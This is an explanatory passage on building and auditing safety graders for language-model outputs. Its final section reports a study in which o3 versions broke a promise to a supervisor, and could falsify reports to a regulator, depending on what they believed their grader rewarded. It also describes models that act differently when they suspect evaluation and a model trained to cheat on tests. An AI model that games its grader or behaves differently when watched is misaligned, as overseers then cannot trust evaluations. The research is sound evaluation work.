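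Blocking individual outputs requires a verdict that is accurate near the threshold. Deciding whether to release a model requires an estimate of its rate of harmful outputs, with a margin of error. Training favours a score, because a yes-or-no verdict doesn't distinguish between answers that pass, but training also exploits the score's errors. Suppose developers train a policy to minimise the fitted harm score in the example, with $\beta = 1$ and a reference policy that gives detail half the time. On hazardous topics, the share of detailed answers rises from 50% to 67%. Training on the true measure of harm would reduce it to 12%.

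### Which pairs to collect, and whether to keep the score

In both halves of the example, the data contained too few of the cases that matter. Testers can correct this by collecting pairs in which one answer to a prompt is acceptable and the other is not. In the example, only the hazardous prompts have such pairs. Fitting the score to those pairs alone gives detail a weight of 2, its true effect on those prompts. Testers would still need labels, or comparisons across prompts, to learn the weight on topic and set the cut-off.

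To make their pairs, Zangooei and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2 take each labelled response and write another response to the same prompt that should receive the opposite verdict. DeepSeek-R1 then compared the two in both orders, and the researchers kept the pair only if both comparisons agreed with the intended verdicts.

Ideally, the two responses differ only in what makes one unacceptable, but that is hard to achieve. In an example from their appendix, the prompt asks how to pickpocket a stranger. The original response gives some tips, and the new one politely refuses and offers to discuss personal safety. A grader could learn from such pairs that polite refusals are safe, and then miss a response that opens with a refusal but then gives the tips. Testers would also need to include pairs containing responses like that.

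A reusable score lets testers move the cut-off when a policy changes, send the highest-scoring transcripts to people first, and check the score before anyone optimises against it. A verdict fitted at one cut-off contains less information about where a stricter cut-off would fall. Some evidence also suggests that scores can be learned efficiently. When comparisons were scarce, a separate scoring model predicted judgements of which response was safer more accurately than DPO's implicit score did. But the DPO model was a policy that writes responses, not a grader trained to give verdicts.

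Fitting the grader as a verdict makes the most sense when the line between safe and unsafe is fixed and the model is small, because the grader then has less to represent. If testers expect the line to move, a score trained on both comparisons and labels is a reasonable compromise, provided they check its verdicts on safe responses that resemble unsafe ones.

### Using several criteria

Another way to handle the example is to ask two questions, whether the topic is hazardous and whether the answer contains technical detail, and flag the transcript if both answers are yes. Each question is simple enough for the additive model, and the rule supplies the interaction that the model couldn't represent. Separate criteria also make sense when judges would otherwise trade one consideration against another. For instance, the overall preferences of the clinicians studied by Elhassan and colleagues didn't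 show how often answers were harmful.

*Exploring Safety Alignment Evaluation of LLMs in Chinese Mental Health Dialogues* (2025) scores each response on five yes-or-no criteria and adds up the passes. This makes errors easy to trace, but a response with one serious failure can still score 4 out of 5. Many safety policies instead count a response as unsafe if it fails any criterion. Passing the other criteria then can't offset a failure, but false alarms accumulate. If each of five criteria wrongly fails 5% of safe responses, and the errors are independent, the rule flags 23% of safe responses.

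In *Reliable to Expressive*, Lim, Choi and Kim (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter grader to apply whatever criteria its instructions contain and to pass a response only if it meets all of them. About 28,000 training examples used fixed criteria written by people. For about 27,000 more, the researchers gave GPT-4.1 a response with its correct label and had it write criteria that would justify the label. They discarded criteria that didn't lead a separate judge to the same verdict.

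Each grader judged 520 responses about financial risks such as fraud and money laundering under three sets of criteria. Of these responses, 60% were unsafe. One set of criteria covered whether the response carried out a harmful behaviour, another whether it broke a stated policy, and the third whether it helped an attacker.

| Grader | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 59.6% | 84.2% |
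| gpt-oss-20B | 91.0% | 92.3% |
| Lim and colleagues, fixed criteria only | 91.7% | 93.2% |
| Lim and colleagues, both kinds mixed from the start | 89.2% | 92.8% |
| Lim and colleagues, generated criteria added gradually | 94.1% | 94.9% |

Mixing in the generated criteria from the start made the grader worse, and adding them gradually made it better. Lim and colleagues suggest that the generated criteria contain errors, and that these errors do less damage once the grader has learned a stable rule. These results come from one training run per version.

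The grader was also harder to fool with disclaimers. One user asked for a script to bombard a bank customer with login requests until the customer approved one by mistake. The response had a disclaimer saying it was educational, but it supplied a nearly complete program. Four general models accepted the response, but the trained grader flagged it.

However, the test doesn't establish that the grader follows its criteria. The correct labels were the same under all three sets of criteria, so a grader that ignored them would have given the same verdicts each time and looked stable. A stricter test would change what counts as unsafe and check whether the verdicts change too. Alloula and colleagues did this with other graders, and most of the verdicts that should have changed didn't.

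A grader that follows written criteria is easier to maintain. Lim and colleagues point out that testers can try revised criteria on old transcripts and see which verdicts change before adopting them. Testers can also tell whether a mistake came from a gap in the criteria or from the grader's failure to apply them.

### Auditing the grader

An audit should measure the decision that the grader will make. If the grader is used to estimate a rate, the audit should measure its errors on a random sample of the outputs in question. If it chooses between answers to the same prompt, the audit should measure how often it picks the better one and how often it gives a tie. If it blocks outputs, the audit should count missed cases and false alarms near the blocking threshold, separately for each kind of transcript. In the invented example, a separate check on hazardous topics would have exposed both faulty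 graders.

Averages can hide large differences in real data too. Elhassan and colleagues found that 38% of answers to pathology questions failed on accuracy or harmlessness, while almost no answers in general surgery or endocrinology did. They caution that some specialties may have had harder questions.

Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that researchers who build reward models and those who build evaluation metrics solve the same problem but rarely read each other's work. Fewer than 10% of the citations in Gehrmann's sample crossed between the fields. As a result, reward-model benchmarks usually test whether a model identifies the best output rather than calibration, whether its scores mean the same thing from one output to the next. A grader with a fixed cut-off depends on calibration, so a high rank on such a benchmark is weak evidence that the grader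 will give good verdicts.

Gehrmann also found that a small specialised grader can be more accurate than a much larger general one. On a hard test, CometKiwi, a translation metric with 550 million parameters, identified the better of two English-to-Chinese translations 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. For Chinese-to-English translations, GPT-4o was more accurate, at 77% compared with 59% for CometKiwi.

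Despite these similarities, Gehrmann advises against using one model for both jobs, because a measure becomes less reliable once a system has trained against it. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) report in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that reward models take on biases from the language models they start from, so a second grader built from the same language model may share the first one's mistakes.

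### When the graded model acts on beliefs about its grader

The over-optimisation discussed so far can happen even when the graded model has no information about its grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether models also act on what they believe their grader rewards.

When a grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows the developers. To distinguish them, the researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented articles, memos and similar documents. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other's stated the reverse. The first copy should be more honest if the model follows its developers, and the second should be more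 honest if it follows its grader.

Researchers tested an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run with no safety training. Both versions had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that they needed to finish a coding task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
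|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's behavior also depended more on its beliefs about the grader in a second test, where it could falsify reports to a regulator. The researchers repeated the method with harmless coding habits, such as using single or double quotation marks, on four versions of o3 and 14 sets of tasks. On average, the models' tendency to side with the grader grew during training, while their choices between users, leadership and an invented EU law changed much less.

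To check the method, the researchers applied it to gpt-oss-120b before and after another group had trained it to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's supposed preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. The method was less reliable with a model trained to please users, which appeared to shift slightly towards that preference in three of four sets of tasks. The researchers think this model had learned its goal poorly. They also can't rule out that another difference between the documents affected the results.

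The study exposes a problem that neither a score nor a verdict can solve. Suppose a model, like the late version of o3, behaves as if honesty is rewarded during a safety evaluation and only finished tasks count in ordinary use. A perfect grader would find broken promises in 9% of the evaluation transcripts, and human labels on those transcripts would confirm the figure. But the rate in ordinary use would be 87%, so the evaluation transcripts wouldn't represent how the model normally behaves.

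If developers trained the model on scores similar to the grader's, the model may have learned both to produce outputs that the grader overrates and what graders of this kind look for. An evaluation grader with different training data, a different starting model and criteria that weren't used to train the model should share fewer mistakes with the training score. The model could still guess that it is being graded, so testers also need transcripts from ordinary use, where it has less reason to expect a grader.

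Telling a model what its grader rewards and watching its response is an unreliable test. Højmark and colleagues found that some models recognised the set-up and sided with users because they thought the evaluators would reward that. They recommend tracking this tendency throughout training, since a model that correctly guesses what its grader rewards gets high scores and leaves training nothing to correct.
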